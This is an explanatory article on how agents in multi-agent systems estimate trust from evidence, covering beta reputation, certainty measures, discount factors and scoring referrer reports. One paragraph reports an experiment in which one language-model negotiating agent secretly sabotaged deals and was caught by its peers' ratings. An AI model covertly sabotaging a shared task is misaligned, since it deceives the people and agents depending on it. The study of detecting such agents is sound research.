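# How agents update their trust in other agents without hand-tuned discount factors

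## Trust as a running estimate from evidence

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, sometimes including people, that act on their own and depend on one another. One agent buys data from another, hands it part of a calculation, or takes its word about a third. Agents can't inspect one another's inner workings, so each has to judge from experience which others to rely on. Researchers in this field use "trust" narrowly to mean a prediction, drawn from past dealings, of how likely an agent is to deliver next time. *Reputation assessment* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, describes trust as a tool for deciding whether to interact with another agent and for choosing among possible partners.

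The evidence for such a prediction arrives a few outcomes at a time, and the agents may change in the meantime. A seller may lower its quality, or an operator may swap one language model for another behind the same name. The usual way to account for this is to multiply old evidence by a fixed fraction, the discount factor, which a programmer chooses in advance. Most methods that don't use a hand-chosen fraction start from a running count of good and bad outcomes.

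The evaluator is the agent that keeps the rating, and a provider is an agent whose reliability it rates. The evaluator chooses one of several providers of the same service and sees only whether the outcome was good or bad. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) adds the conditions that a provider treats all its customers alike and does not adjust its conduct to rewards or punishments. Under these conditions, the evaluator's task is to tell good providers from bad ones rather than to make them behave better.

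### From counts to an estimate

Suppose a provider has a fixed but unknown success rate x, somewhere between 0 and 1. Before the first outcome the evaluator has no reason to favour one value over another, and its belief is a flat line at height 1 across that range. A good outcome multiplies the height at every point by x, since a provider with a high rate was more likely to produce it. A bad outcome multiplies the height by 1 − x. After each step the evaluator rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1 again. After r good and s bad outcomes the curve is

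f(x) = xʳ(1 − x)ˢ / ∫₀¹ yʳ(1 − y)ˢ dy

Statisticians call this a beta distribution. It piles up around the rates that fit the record and grows narrower as the record grows longer.

The evidence pair (r, s) determines the whole curve, so an agent only has to add new counts to the old ones to update its belief. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses this fact in a rating scheme for online markets. It estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good as the mean of the curve, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A provider with seven good outcomes and one bad one gets 8/10, or 0.80. The counts can also be fractions, so a deal that half satisfied the buyer can count as (0.5, 0.5).

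The extra 1 and 2 in the formula come from Pierre-Simon Laplace. They act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the record begins, so a first good outcome raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 rather than to 1. *Evidence-Based Trust* (Wang and Singh, 2010) drops them and uses r/(r + s), the share of good outcomes. For the record (7, 1), that gives 0.875, which is also where the curve peaks.

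They chose r/(r + s) because of discounting. Once an evaluator shrinks old evidence, the total can fall below a single outcome, and the two imaginary outcomes in Laplace's formula then outweigh the real ones. A record that has shrunk to (0.4, 0.1) still has four parts good to one part bad, and r/(r + s) keeps its score at 0.80, while Laplace's formula lowers it to 0.56. However, r/(r + s) gives a newcomer with one success and no failures a score of 1.00. The earlier *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems* (Wang and Singh, 2007) kept Laplace's formula so that one good observation would not lead anyone to rule out bad ones. The later model needs a separate measure of certainty to show how little evidence supports such a score. For longer records the choice hardly matters. A provider with 40 good outcomes in 50 scores 0.80 with r/(r + s) and 0.79 with Laplace's formula.

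Some agents built on language models still use this kind of counting. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five such agents negotiated twenty times in a row while one secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each negotiation, every agent reported how much good and bad conduct it had seen in the others, and the beta rule turned these reports into ratings, giving older counts less weight. In the main setting, the honest agents rated the saboteur below everyone else in 89.5 to 95.4% of assessments. Two alternatives, in which the language model worked out the scores itself, did better with one model but fell to about 75% with another.

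Language models can also judge reliability from a log of past interactions. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, small models did so only 40 to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

In the negotiation experiment, the saboteur's rating stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5, because the agents reported far less bad evidence about the saboteur than good evidence about the others. This points to a gap in the method, since a rating near 0.5 may belong either to a provider that fails half the time or to one about which the evaluator has learned almost nothing.

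### How much evidence stands behind the estimate

Wang and colleagues compare a provider that has delivered one good outcome in two with another that has delivered 100 in 200. Both formulas give each provider a probability of 0.50, but the central 95% of the belief curve runs from a success rate of 0.09 to 0.91 for the first provider and from 0.43 to 0.57 for the second. One more good outcome raises the first provider's mean from 0.50 to 0.60 but leaves the second's at 0.50, to two decimal places. An evaluator that stores only the probability cannot distinguish these two cases.

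One solution is to build caution into the estimate. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that rates agents by their share of correct answers but, for high-stakes decisions, uses the Wilson lower bound, the bottom end of a 95% confidence interval for that share. The provider with one good outcome in two then scores 0.09, and the one with 100 in 200 scores 0.43. This works as a safeguard, but a provider with 15 good outcomes in 100 also scores 0.09, so the score doesn't distinguish a provider with little history from one known to be poor. An evaluator deciding whether to give a provider a trial would want to know the difference.

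The more common approach keeps certainty as a second number between 0 and 1, alongside the probability. Audun Jøsang, who developed a calculus for uncertain beliefs called subjective logic, defines it as

certainty = (r + s)/(r + s + 2)

Jøsang's certainty after n outcomes is n/(n + 2), which is 0 with no evidence, 0.50 after two outcomes and 0.99 after two hundred. (An earlier version used n/(n + 1).) In the beta model, Laplace's estimate is a weighted average of the observed share of good outcomes and 0.5, the estimate with no evidence. Jøsang's certainty is the weight on the observed share. For a record of 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, the weight is 10/12, and the average is 10/12 × 0.80 + 2/12 × 0.50 = 0.75, the same as Laplace's 9/12.

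The value 2 in the formula is a convention. In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) try to derive the formula from four requirements: belief and disbelief are in the ratio of good to bad evidence; belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1; uncertainty is total when there is no evidence; and uncertainty vanishes as evidence grows without limit. They say these requirements leave the constant open, and they interpret it as a soft threshold, the amount of evidence at which an opinion starts to form. The requirements don't determine the rest of the formula either, because Wang and Singh's quite different measure, described below, also satisfies all four. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses 2 because it reproduces Laplace's rule.

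Jøsang's formula contains only the total r + s, and Wang and Singh object to that. Four outcomes give a certainty of 0.67 whether all four were bad or two were bad and two good. Intuitively a unanimous record settles more than a divided one. Their alternative starts from the belief curve. Ignorance is the flat line at height 1, so they measure how far the evidence has pulled the curve away from that line:

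certainty = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(x) − 1| dx

The certainty is half the area between the curve and the flat line. The area under each is 1, so the area where the curve is above the line equals the area where it is below. The integral counts both, so it is halved. After a single bad outcome, for instance, the curve is 2(1 − x), which crosses the flat line at x = 0.5. This forms two triangles, each with base 0.5, height 1 and area 0.25. Their total area is 0.5, so the certainty is 0.25.

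Wang and Singh prove that certainty rises with the amount of evidence if the ratio of good to bad outcomes stays the same. One good outcome in two gives a certainty of 0.19, and 100 in 200 gives 0.82. They also prove that, for a fixed number of outcomes, certainty falls as the record becomes more evenly divided. Four bad outcomes out of four give 0.54, three out of four give 0.35, and two out of four give 0.29. More evidence can therefore leave an evaluator less certain. For example, certainty is 0.72 after ten bad outcomes in a row, but drops to 0.56 if ten good ones follow.

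The gain requires some computation. No closed formula is known for recovering the evidence counts from a certainty, so an evaluator that needs them has to search numerically. Jøsang's version needs one division. Taylor and colleagues describe another measure, from a trust model called TRAVOS, that takes the share of the belief curve within a set distance of its mean. The designer must choose that distance.

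### When the order of the evidence matters

As long as the provider's success rate stays fixed, an evaluator that updates after every outcome ends up exactly where it would have been had it waited and counted everything at once. Take two good outcomes followed by a bad one. Laplace's estimate goes from 1/2 to 2/3, to 3/4, to 3/5. With the bad outcome first it goes to 1/3, to 2/4, and again to 3/5. A single update with the pair (2, 1) gives 3/5 directly. The reason lies in the curve: each outcome multiplies it by x or by 1 − x, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. In symbols, a batch (r, s) followed by a batch (r′, s′) gives

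xʳ(1 − x)ˢ × xʳ′(1 − x)ˢ′ = xʳ⁺ʳ′(1 − x)ˢ⁺ˢ′

and the rescaling at the end takes care of the rest.

*The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) separates two consequences of this kind of reasoning. One is order independence, which means that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect the final belief. The other, which Sarnoff calls prior sufficiency, is that the latest belief holds everything useful from the past, so the evaluator can discard its log and keep two numbers per provider. Both require that the outcomes be independent given the rate and that the evaluator not count the same outcome twice, as might happen if it also collects reports from other agents. Jøsang and Ismail point out that order matters once an evaluator gives old evidence less weight than new.

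An evaluator has reason to give old outcomes less weight when a provider's rate of good outcomes changes. Suppose a provider has a record of 40 good and 10 bad outcomes, and its next 50 outcomes are 25 good and 25 bad. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap as wide as the one between 0.80 and 0.50 would occur by chance only a few times in a thousand. The provider has probably changed, though the evaluator cannot be sure.

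| Evidence | r/(r + s) | (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) | Certainty, Jøsang | Certainty, Wang and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record (40, 10) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| New batch (25, 25) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Both together (65, 35) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Keeping every outcome gives an estimate of 0.65. If the provider's success rate did drop from 0.80 to 0.50, it was never 0.65. The evaluator will keep preferring this provider to a steady rival with a success rate of 0.60, and the error shrinks slowly. If half of all new outcomes are good, the estimate falls to 0.60 after 50 new outcomes and to 0.55 after 200. The certainty measures don't reveal the drop either. By both measures, the combined record looks more certain than either of its parts, because both depend only on the total numbers of successes and failures. They are the same whether the 35 failures are spread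 evenly over the 100 outcomes or concentrated in the second half.

Keeping only the new batch gives an estimate of 0.50, which is the better guide if the provider has changed for good. But the evaluator has discarded half of its evidence, and the central 95% of its belief curve stretches from 0.37 to 0.63. If an outage lasting a few days caused the failures, the discarded record would have been the better guide to what comes next.

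Starting afresh with each batch does more damage when the batches are smaller. A provider with a steady rate of 0.80 will deliver three or fewer good outcomes in a batch of five about 26% of the time, and an evaluator that looks only at the latest batch will then estimate that rate at 0.60 or lower. If outcomes arrive one at a time, r/(r + s) jumps between 0 and 1 and is useless for choosing a provider.

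If an evaluator keeps some share of the old counts, its estimate will fall between 0.50 and 0.65. The right value in that range depends on how quickly this provider changes, which the evaluator cannot work out from two totals.

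## Fixed discount factors and what they cost

To keep a share of the old counts, Jøsang and Ismail multiply both by the discount factor, λ, before adding each new outcome:

new r = λ × old r + latest good outcomes

new s = λ × old s + latest bad outcomes

At λ = 1 the rule is plain counting, and at λ = 0 only the latest outcome remains. In between, an outcome's weight falls to λᵏ after k further updates. With λ = 0.9, the weight is 35% after ten updates and 12% after twenty. As with plain counting, the evaluator needs to store only the two counts. Jøsang and Ismail suggest adjusting λ to how fast the evaluator expects the provider to change, but they give no way to calculate it.

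*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives a small example of the effect of a fixed discount factor. A provider delivers five good outcomes in a row. Plain counting gives the record (5, 0), which Laplace's formula turns into an estimate of 6/7, or 0.86. With a discount factor of λ = 0.5, the good count goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375, and the estimate is 2.9375/3.9375, or 0.75. After one bad outcome, the plain estimate falls to 6/8, or 0.75. The discounted record becomes (0.97, 1), so the single failure slightly outweighs the five successes and the estimate falls to just under 0.50.

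Which evaluator reacted correctly depends on the provider. A provider with a steady success rate of 0.80 fails once in five attempts on average, so a single failure doesn't justify lowering its rating to 0.50. But if the provider has just broken down, a rating of 0.75 is far too high.

### The ceiling on evidence

In the example the good count crept towards 2 and would never have passed it. Let N be the total evidence, r + s, when outcomes arrive one at a time. Each update turns N into λN + 1, so after n outcomes

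N = 1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

As n grows, λⁿ vanishes and N approaches 1/(1 − λ). At that level, the evidence lost in each update exactly equals the one outcome gained. The ceiling is 2 outcomes' worth of evidence at λ = 0.5, 10 at λ = 0.9 and 100 at λ = 0.99. (In their prose, ElSalamouny and colleagues put the figure for 0.9 at eight. Their own equation gives a limit of 12 for a total that includes Laplace's two imaginary outcomes, which leaves ten.)

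The ceiling applies per update, so it also depends on how the evaluator groups its evidence. If outcomes arrive in batches of five and the evaluator discounts once per batch, λ = 0.9 lets the record grow to 50 outcomes. The same λ can therefore give two systems quite different lengths of memory.

A fixed discount factor limits how much evidence an evaluator can accumulate, and so how certain it can become. Jøsang's measure of certainty, N/(N + 2), can't exceed 0.50 at λ = 0.5 or 0.83 at λ = 0.9, however long the two parties have dealt with each other. At λ = 0.9, an evaluator that has seen ten thousand outcomes is no more certain about a provider than one that has seen ten and counts them without discounting.

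Laplace's formula also caps the rating. In Jøsang and Ismail's simulation of a provider that delivers only good outcomes, the rating, converted to a probability, levels off at 0.92 with λ = 0.9, at 0.75 with λ = 0.5 and at 0.67 with λ = 0. The simpler formula r/(r + s) has no such cap.

A third cost falls on either formula: the estimate never settles. Under plain counting, the estimate for a steady provider closes in on the true rate x. Under discounting, r/(r + s) keeps swinging around x with a standard deviation that approaches

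√( x(1 − x) × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) )

With a discount factor of λ = 0.9, the trust estimate for a provider with a steady success rate of 0.80 has a standard deviation of 0.09. Even after thousands of outcomes from each provider, an evaluator using this factor will rank a rival with a steady rate of 0.70 above the better provider about a quarter of the time. With λ = 0.99, this happens about 1% of the time.

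A fixed discount factor does let the evaluator respond faster when an agent's behavior changes. In another of Jøsang and Ismail's simulations, 25 good outcomes precede 25 bad ones. Without discounting, the estimate falls back to 0.50 only after all 25 bad outcomes. With λ = 0.9 it drops below 0.50 after seven bad outcomes, and with λ = 0.7 after two.

The provider from the previous section, which delivered 40 good outcomes in its first 50 and 25 in its next 50, illustrates both the benefit and the drawback of a fixed discount factor. The table gives the average value of r/(r + s) if the provider's success rate dropped from 0.80 to 0.50 after the first 50 outcomes. The last column gives the standard deviation for a provider whose success rate stays at 0.80.

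| λ | Most evidence held | Estimate 10 outcomes after the drop | Estimate 50 outcomes after the drop | Long-run swing if the rate stays at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 0.75 | 0.65 | shrinks to 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

### Windows, clocks and damping

Other schemes reduce the weight of old evidence differently, and each has a parameter that the designer must choose. A sliding window keeps the latest outcomes at full weight and drops the rest. eBay's early feedback score, for example, summed ratings of +1, 0 and −1 from the previous six months.

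A window of ten outcomes and a discount factor of 0.9 hold the same amount of evidence, but ten outcomes after a change, the window contains none of the old behaviour, while the discounted record still gives it about 35% of the weight. The discounted estimate varies less because it also uses older outcomes. For a steady rate of 0.80, its standard deviation is 0.09, against 0.13 for the window. The window's estimate also moves when an old failure drops out, even though the provider's behaviour hasn't changed, and the evaluator has to store each outcome in the window.

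Some designs use both a limited history and recency weights. In *Using Recency and Relevance to Assess Trust and Reputation*, Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths limit the history to as many interactions as the evaluator considers relevant and give the recent ones among them more weight. They would like the evaluator to set the length of the history separately for each provider, but leave that to future work.

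FIRE, a trust model for systems that agents can join and leave freely, measures a rating's age in time rather than in outcomes, as the recursive rule does. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, weight a rating of age t by e^(−t/τ) and take the weighted average. The designer has to choose the time constant τ, which they describe as "hand-picked" for each application. In their example, a rating should count half as much after five days, so τ is about 7.2 days and the rating's weight is multiplied by about 0.87 each day.

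Discounting ratings by elapsed time makes the maximum evidence about a provider depend on how often it is rated. With that setting, a provider rated once a day can accumulate at most about 8 ratings' worth of evidence, one rated ten times a day about 73, and one rated once a month barely more than a single rating. Using elapsed time makes sense if providers change with the calendar, for instance when an operator installs updates, but counting outcomes fits better if they change with use.

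The two approaches also differ when no new evidence arrives. Under the recursive rule, a silent provider's record stays as it was. In FIRE, all the weights shrink together, so the weighted average doesn't move, but a separate reliability score, which rises with the sum of the weights, goes down. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, also shrink the counts periodically during inactivity. They study a wireless network whose devices forward one another's traffic and shut out those that misbehave, and they want an excluded device to be able to redeem itself without being observed. But they shrink both counts by the same factor, including the two imaginary outcomes, so neither the ratio between them nor the verdict changes. The device becomes easier to rehabilitate once new evidence comes in, but inactivity alone doesn't clear it. If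 they had left the imaginary outcomes at full weight, as Jøsang and Ismail do, the estimate would have drifted back towards 0.5.

SPORAS, an early reputation scheme for online communities, lets the amount of forgetting vary with the rating itself. Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, start every newcomer at 0 and let reputations rise to at most 3,000. If x is a user's reputation as a fraction of that maximum and W is the latest rating, between 0.1 and 1, the update is

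new x = x + g × (W − x), with g = damping × rater's reputation / θ

where the rater's reputation is also a fraction of the maximum. This is discounting with λ = 1 − g. The designer chooses θ, the effective number of ratings that count; Zacharia and Maes use 10 in one simulation and 30 in another. The damping is close to 1 for users with low reputations, 0.9 at three quarters of the maximum and 0.5 at the top. With θ = 10 and a rater of the highest standing, λ is therefore about 0.90 for a poorly rated user and 0.95 for one at the very top.

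Zacharia and Maes took the idea from chess ratings, where an established player's score moves slowly. The length of memory differs between users, but it depends on how high a user's reputation is, not on how much the user's behavior has varied. A top-rated seller whose quality collapses therefore keeps its standing longer than a mid-rated seller would, and evaluators have the most to lose from relying on a top-rated seller.

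### Choosing λ from the length of a steady stretch

Buchegger and Le Boudec offer the nearest thing to a recipe for λ itself. They start from the ceiling. If the provider's success rate stays at x, the discounted counts settle on average at x/(1 − λ) good and (1 − x)/(1 − λ) bad outcomes. Those are the counts that an evaluator without discounting would expect to hold after 1/(1 − λ) outcomes. So they tell the designer to decide first how many outcomes the evaluator should treat as coming from one unchanged provider. Call that number m. Setting 1/(1 − λ) = m gives

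λ = 1 − 1/m

Ten outcomes give λ = 0.90, fifty give 0.98 and a hundred give 0.99.

This replaces an obscure number with one that a designer can at least think about, but it doesn't supply the number. Buchegger and Le Boudec describe m as the order of magnitude of the number of observations over which one believes it makes sense to assume steady behaviour, and they give no method for estimating it. ElSalamouny and colleagues make the same complaint, and add that they know of nothing in the literature that justifies one value of λ over another.

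A correct m does not guarantee a good estimate either. The provider in the table above was steady for fifty outcomes at a time, so the rule gives λ = 0.98. Fifty outcomes after the provider's rate drops to 0.50, the estimate is still 0.58. Measuring how much error the choice of λ adds on average requires a model of how providers change.

### The expected error when a provider keeps switching

ElSalamouny and colleagues use a hidden Markov model. The provider is in one of several states, each with its own success rate. After every outcome it may move to another state, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The evaluator sees the outcomes but not the state. In their illustration, a provider in its good state succeeds 95% of the time and has a 1% chance of leaving that state after each outcome. In its bad state it succeeds 5% of the time and has a 25% chance of leaving.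 The evaluator would see runs of about a hundred mostly good outcomes, interrupted by runs of about four mostly bad ones.

Let p be the true probability that the next outcome is good, given the state the provider is in. The evaluator doesn't know p. It has a discounted count r of good outcomes and uses Laplace's formula. In the long run its evidence is at the ceiling, so the estimate is (r + 1)/a, where a = 2 + 1/(1 − λ). The error is the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth:

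error = E[ ((r + 1)/a − p)² ] = E[(r + 1)²]/a² − 2E[p(r + 1)]/a + E[p²]

E stands for the average over a very long run. The first term grows with the size and variation of the estimate, and the last with those of the truth. The middle term is subtracted because it measures how much the two move together, so a large amount is subtracted when the estimate follows the provider closely.

To evaluate the terms, let μ be the provider's average success rate and Gₖ the chance that two outcomes k steps apart are both good. Then

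E[r] = μ/(1 − λ) and E[p] = μ

E[r²] = (μ + 2(λG₁ + λ²G₂ + λ³G₃ + …))/(1 − λ²)

E[pr] = G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …

and E[p²] is the average of p² over the states, weighted by the share of time the provider spends in each. ElSalamouny and colleagues compute the Gₖ from the matrix of switching probabilities and add up the infinite series, which gives an exact formula in λ and the provider's properties. It holds for any provider that can get from every state to every other and doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle.

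The result is too complicated to solve for the best λ, so they evaluated it for a test case, a provider with four states whose success rates are 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. After each outcome, the provider stays in its state with probability s, which they call its stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three with equal probability. It spends a quarter of its time in each state, so μ is 0.5.

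With s = 0.9, this provider has Gₖ = 0.25 + 0.145 × 0.867ᵏ. The 0.25 is the chance that two unrelated outcomes are both good. The 0.145 is the variance of the four success rates, and the covariance between outcomes is multiplied by (4s − 1)/3 = 0.867 at each step. With λ = 0.5, the three terms of the mean squared error sum to 0.289 − 0.611 + 0.359 = 0.037. The square root is 0.19, so the estimate is typically off by 19 percentage points.

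ElSalamouny and colleagues plotted the error against λ for twelve levels of stability. The table gives values of their formula for five of these levels. "Full record" is the limit as λ approaches 1.

| Stability | Average stay in a state (outcomes) | Best λ | Error at best λ | Error at λ = 0.5 | Error at λ = 0.9 | Error, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | near 1 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0 |
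| 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.109 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.141 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.145 |

For unstable providers, it is best not to discount past outcomes. At a stability of 0.25, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so recent outcomes don't help predict the next one, and the provider's success rate is effectively 0.5. An estimate based on the full record matches that rate exactly. Not discounting is also best at stabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.4. At 0.4, recent outcomes help slightly in predicting the next one, but not enough to make up for the noise that a short memory adds.

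Discounting helps once the provider is more likely to stay than to move. The best λ then rises with stability, from about 0.2 at a stability of 0.6 to 0.45 at 0.8, 0.62 at 0.9 and 0.90 at 0.995. A low λ suits a provider that will soon move, but as the stays grow longer, the evaluator can average over more outcomes.

The full record does worse and worse over the same range. Its estimate tends to 0.5 whatever state the provider is in, and the resulting error is larger the longer the provider stays in each state. At a stability of exactly 1, however, the provider never changes and the full record is perfect. ElSalamouny and colleagues show that the error has no single limit as stability and λ both approach 1, because its value depends on which approaches 1 faster. In the very long run, plain counting is thus the best possible method for a provider that never changes and close to the worst for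 one that changes every thousand outcomes. Within the first few hundred outcomes, though, the two providers would usually look the same, and plain counting would work well for both.

In the test case, the 1 − 1/m rule sets λ too high if m is given its natural reading, the average stay in a state. For a stability of 0.9, m is 10 and the rule gives λ = 0.90, with an error of 0.060. The best value, λ = 0.62, has an error of 0.036. For a stability of 0.99, the rule gives λ = 0.99 and an error of 0.080, about four times the minimum. This happens because the evaluator may make its estimate at any point in a stay, often near the beginning, when a memory as long as the whole stay includes many outcomes from the previous one. The best amount of evidence to hold is about 2.6 outcomes for stays of ten, 7.7 for stays of a hundred and 20 for stays of a thousand, so a stay ten times as long justifies only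 about three times the memory.

The rule overshoots in this test because the four success rates lie far apart, which makes stale evidence very harmful. If the rates were 0.60, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.40 instead, with the stability still at 0.99, the formula would put the best λ at about 0.99, which is what the rule recommends. The provider would switch as often as before, but each switch would change its success rate less, so suppressing noise would matter more than discarding stale evidence.

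The two-state provider has long good runs and short bad ones, and its stability averaged over time is 0.98. The best λ for it is about 0.96, which lowers the error by only about 5% compared with no discounting. A bad run lasts four outcomes on average and is usually over before a slowly fading record reflects it. A record that fades faster would reflect the bad run in time but would misestimate the provider throughout the long good runs. For a four-state provider with the same stability, the best λ would be about 0.82.

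So the right discount factor depends on how often a provider switches and how far apart its success rates are, and the evaluator can observe neither directly. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that the choice of λ is critical and that discounting makes sense only for providers that change infrequently. Their analysis leaves out providers that change once and never change back, as when an operator permanently replaces a model. It also treats overrating and underrating a provider as equally bad, though an evaluator about to delegate an important task may worry much more about overrating.

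Using one λ for many providers creates a further problem. Suppose two four-state providers have stabilities of 0.9 and 0.999. The best λ for the first, 0.62, gives an error of 0.035 on the second, five times the minimum, while the best λ for the second, 0.95, gives an error of 0.078 on the first, more than twice the minimum. Any value in between is suboptimal for both. Giving each provider its own λ would solve this, but to calculate it the evaluator would need the provider's success rates and switching probabilities. If it knew those, it would do better to drop λ and calculate directly which state the provider is probably in.

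## Scoring reports and updating trust in their sources

The evaluator can check how well an earlier estimate matched the outcomes that followed, even though it can't see how a provider's behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues base their alternative to a hand-chosen discount factor on this comparison. They develop it for reports from other agents and later apply it to the evaluator's own past record, treating that record as another report.

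### The update

A referrer is an agent that tells the evaluator how a provider has behaved. Its report is an evidence pair (r′, s′), which implies a success rate α′ = r′/(r′ + s′). The evaluator then deals with the provider itself and collects its own pair (r, s), with the rate α = r/(r + s). It compares the two and gives the report an accuracy score q between 0 and 1. The referrer has a record of its own, which changes as follows:

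new good count = λ × old good count + w × q

new bad count = λ × old bad count + w × (1 − q)

A report therefore counts as partly accurate and partly inaccurate. These counts measure the quality of the information, so a referrer that correctly warns of a terrible provider earns a high score.

The weight w is the report's certainty under Wang and Singh's measure. Suppose a provider has delivered ten good outcomes out of ten, and two referrers had reported it as bad, one based on a single failure and the other on a hundred. Their reports have certainties of 0.25 and 0.95, so the second mistake counts almost four times as much against the referrer. (Wang and colleagues print 0.99 for the second figure, but their formula gives 0.95.) In the version they finally recommend, w also includes the certainty of the evaluator's own evidence, because an evaluator that has seen little of the provider can't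 judge reports about it.

A new referrer starts at (1, 1), and its record changes only after the evaluator has dealt with the provider that the referrer reported on. If a referrer keeps earning the same score, its rating r/(r + s) settles at that score. The weight affects only how fast the rating gets there.

Wang and colleagues keep a fixed discount factor, λ, in their rule for referrers, and the designer has to choose its value. They replace it only for rating providers, although they present their approach as free of hand-tuned parameters.

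### Four accuracy scores

The simplest score, Linear, is the gap between the two rates subtracted from 1:

q = 1 − |α − α′|

It takes no account of how much evidence stands behind either rate. Max-Certainty, which Hang, Wang and Singh, in *An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation*, introduced, uses the evaluator's belief curve. It divides the height of that curve at the reported rate by its height at the peak:

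q = α′ʳ(1 − α′)ˢ / αʳ(1 − α)ˢ

Sensitivity reverses the roles. It takes the belief curve that the report implies and divides its height at the observed rate by its height at the peak:

q = αʳ′(1 − α)ˢ′ / α′ʳ′(1 − α′)ˢ′

The intuition behind it comes from Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), who developed the trust model TRAVOS.

Average, the score that Wang and colleagues prefer, also starts from the report's belief curve. It takes the squared distance between the observed rate α and every rate x on the curve, averages these squares using the curve's height as the weight, takes the square root, and subtracts the result from 1. No integral is needed in practice. The mean squared distance from a fixed point equals the squared distance from the mean plus the variance, and both have simple formulas for a beta distribution:

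q = 1 − √( (α − m)² + v )

m = (r′ + 1)/(r′ + s′ + 2) and v = m(1 − m)/(r′ + s′ + 3)

Here m is Laplace's estimate from the reported evidence, and v measures how widely the report's curve spreads around it.

Suppose a referrer reports (6, 4) and the evaluator then observes (8, 2), so the rates are 0.60 and 0.80. The report scores 0.80 under Linear, 0.40 under Max-Certainty, 0.35 under Sensitivity and 0.74 under Average. The report's certainty is 0.45 and the certainty of the evaluator's evidence is 0.52, so the Average score is weighted by 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.24. With λ = 0.9, a new referrer's record goes from (1, 1) to (1.08, 0.96), and its rating rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

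### How the scores behave as evidence grows

Wang and colleagues compare the scores on a slightly inaccurate report. The observed rate is 0.50 and the reported rate is 0.55, and each is based on either about two outcomes or 400.

| Evaluator's evidence | Report | Linear | Max-Certainty | Sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| (1, 1) | (220, 180) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
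| (200, 200) | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| (200, 200) | (220, 180) | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

Max-Certainty falls toward zero when the evaluator has a lot of evidence, and Sensitivity does so when the referrer claims to have a lot. Each score is effectively a number below 1 raised to the power of the number of outcomes. With these rates, that number is about 0.995, so the score is about 0.13 with 400 outcomes and would be practically zero with 4,000, for the same gap of five percentage points.

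Sensitivity is clearly wrong in the second row, because an evaluator that has seen two outcomes cannot refute a referrer that has seen 400. The last row is less clear-cut, but two honest observers who each sampled 400 outcomes from the same provider would differ by at least five percentage points about 16% of the time. A score of 0.13 is too harsh for such a common disagreement. The score is this low because each formula treats one of the two rates as exact and allows for sampling error only in the other.

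Max-Certainty can also give a referrer a low score for having little experience. If the evaluator has seen (800, 200) and the referrer reports (19, 6), the rates are 0.80 and 0.76. A sample of 25 outcomes would often differ from the true rate by that much, yet Max-Certainty scores the report 0.01, while Average scores it 0.90.

Wang and colleagues prove several general properties:

- All four scores stay between 0 and 1.
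- All four are monotonic: for a given report, a larger error brings a lower score. (For Average, the error runs from m rather than from α′.)
- If the two rates differ at all, Max-Certainty falls to 0 as the evaluator's evidence grows without limit, and Sensitivity falls to 0 as the reported evidence does. They call this asymptotic sensitivity, and regard it as a defect.
- As the reported evidence grows, Average approaches 1 − |α − α′|.

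The last property means that Average approaches Linear as reports get longer, so the two differ noticeably only when a referrer has little evidence. Average then usually gives a lower score, because the report's curve is wide. It can give a higher score if the report is badly wrong, because m is closer to 0.5 than the reported rate is. For example, if a referrer reports (0, 1) on a provider with an observed rate of 1, Linear gives 0 and Average gives 0.29.

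Average is stable because it converges to the gap between the rates, but this also makes the score hard to interpret. A referrer that always reports (500, 500) scores about 0.70 when the provider's rate is 0.80, though its reports carry no information. One that reverses the truth and reports (200, 800) still scores 0.40. If the provider's rate were 0.50, both strategies would score nearly 1. A referrer's rating therefore depends partly on which providers it has reported on, so the evaluator can't read it as the share of reports that were honest.

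### Experiments with changing referrers

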